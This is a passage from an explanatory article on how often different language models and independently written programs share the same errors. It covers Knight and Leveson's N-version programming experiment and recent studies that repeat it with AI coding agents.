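Tan and colleagues' figure is low largely because it includes questions that the larger Llama model got right. The other figures cover only questions that two or more models got wrong. Suppose a second model fails 30% of the questions on which the first repeats an error. It chooses the same wrong answer on 60% of those, and in half of these matching cases it gives that answer in every sample. The overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9%, although the two models agree on most of the questions they both get wrong.

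Between these extremes is the figure that matters for a pipeline that accepts an answer only when two models agree: the share of the first model's errors that the second model repeats with the same wrong answer. In the example this share is 18%, so the pipeline would reject the other 82% of the first model's errors.

Agreement also depends on the answer format. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and its author usually makes at least one of them tempting. A short free-text answer or a program can be wrong in many more ways. One way to compare formats is to calculate the share of possible agreement beyond chance that occurs, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). This gives 40% for the four-option leaderboard and 34% for the ten-option one, much closer than the raw rates of 60% and 42%.

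The amount of agreement expected by chance also depends on how researchers measure agreement. Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 87%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random guessing would give 67% on average for questions that two models miss, and 100% for questions that only one misses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measures agreement this way on 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer, which is twice the rate at which two guessers would match. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

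On one of those 160 questions, all 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 did. At least part of this agreement came from flaws in the test. The Colombian benchmark has similar problems. Two of its ten hardest questions asked about a document the models never received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions inflate estimates of shared errors. They may also explain part of the finding that more accurate models share more errors. As models make fewer real mistakes, faulty questions account for a larger share of their errors.

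### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers tested the same idea decades ago on programs written by different people. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, the system runs all of them on each input, and a vote decides the output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that matching outputs were right, which avoids working out the correct answers. Both uses assume that programs by different authors rarely fail on the same input.

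*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

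Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students measured an angle. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, not to an unclear specification.

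#### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the student programs were developed casually and tested too little. They argued that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had never tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested this with 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

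In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs greatly reduced failures, but less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote of three, about 17 times lower. With independent failures at the same individual rates, it would have fallen to about 0.000001, so a forecast that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

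Another objection, from Mark Joseph, is that a vote returns a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no output when it should, which is true of a missile interceptor. The objection has more force for uncertainty estimation. In selective generation, two programs that fail in different ways lead the pipeline to abstain, as it should, so counts of joint failures overstate how many wrong programs an agreement check would accept.

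#### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models, in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification.

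Voting helped here too. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a vote of three failed on 131. That threefold reduction is much smaller than the one the students' programs achieved. The failures were unevenly distributed, and 68% of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, which would have brought the share to roughly 95%. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independence would predict.

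Similar errors across models explain only part of the shortfall. Some tests are harder than others for any program, but the calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult, except in part of the analysis, which separates edge cases. Still, Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty code and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or prompt style, so a developer who can take only a few samples would do better to divide them between models than to ask one model for the same program in Python and Java.
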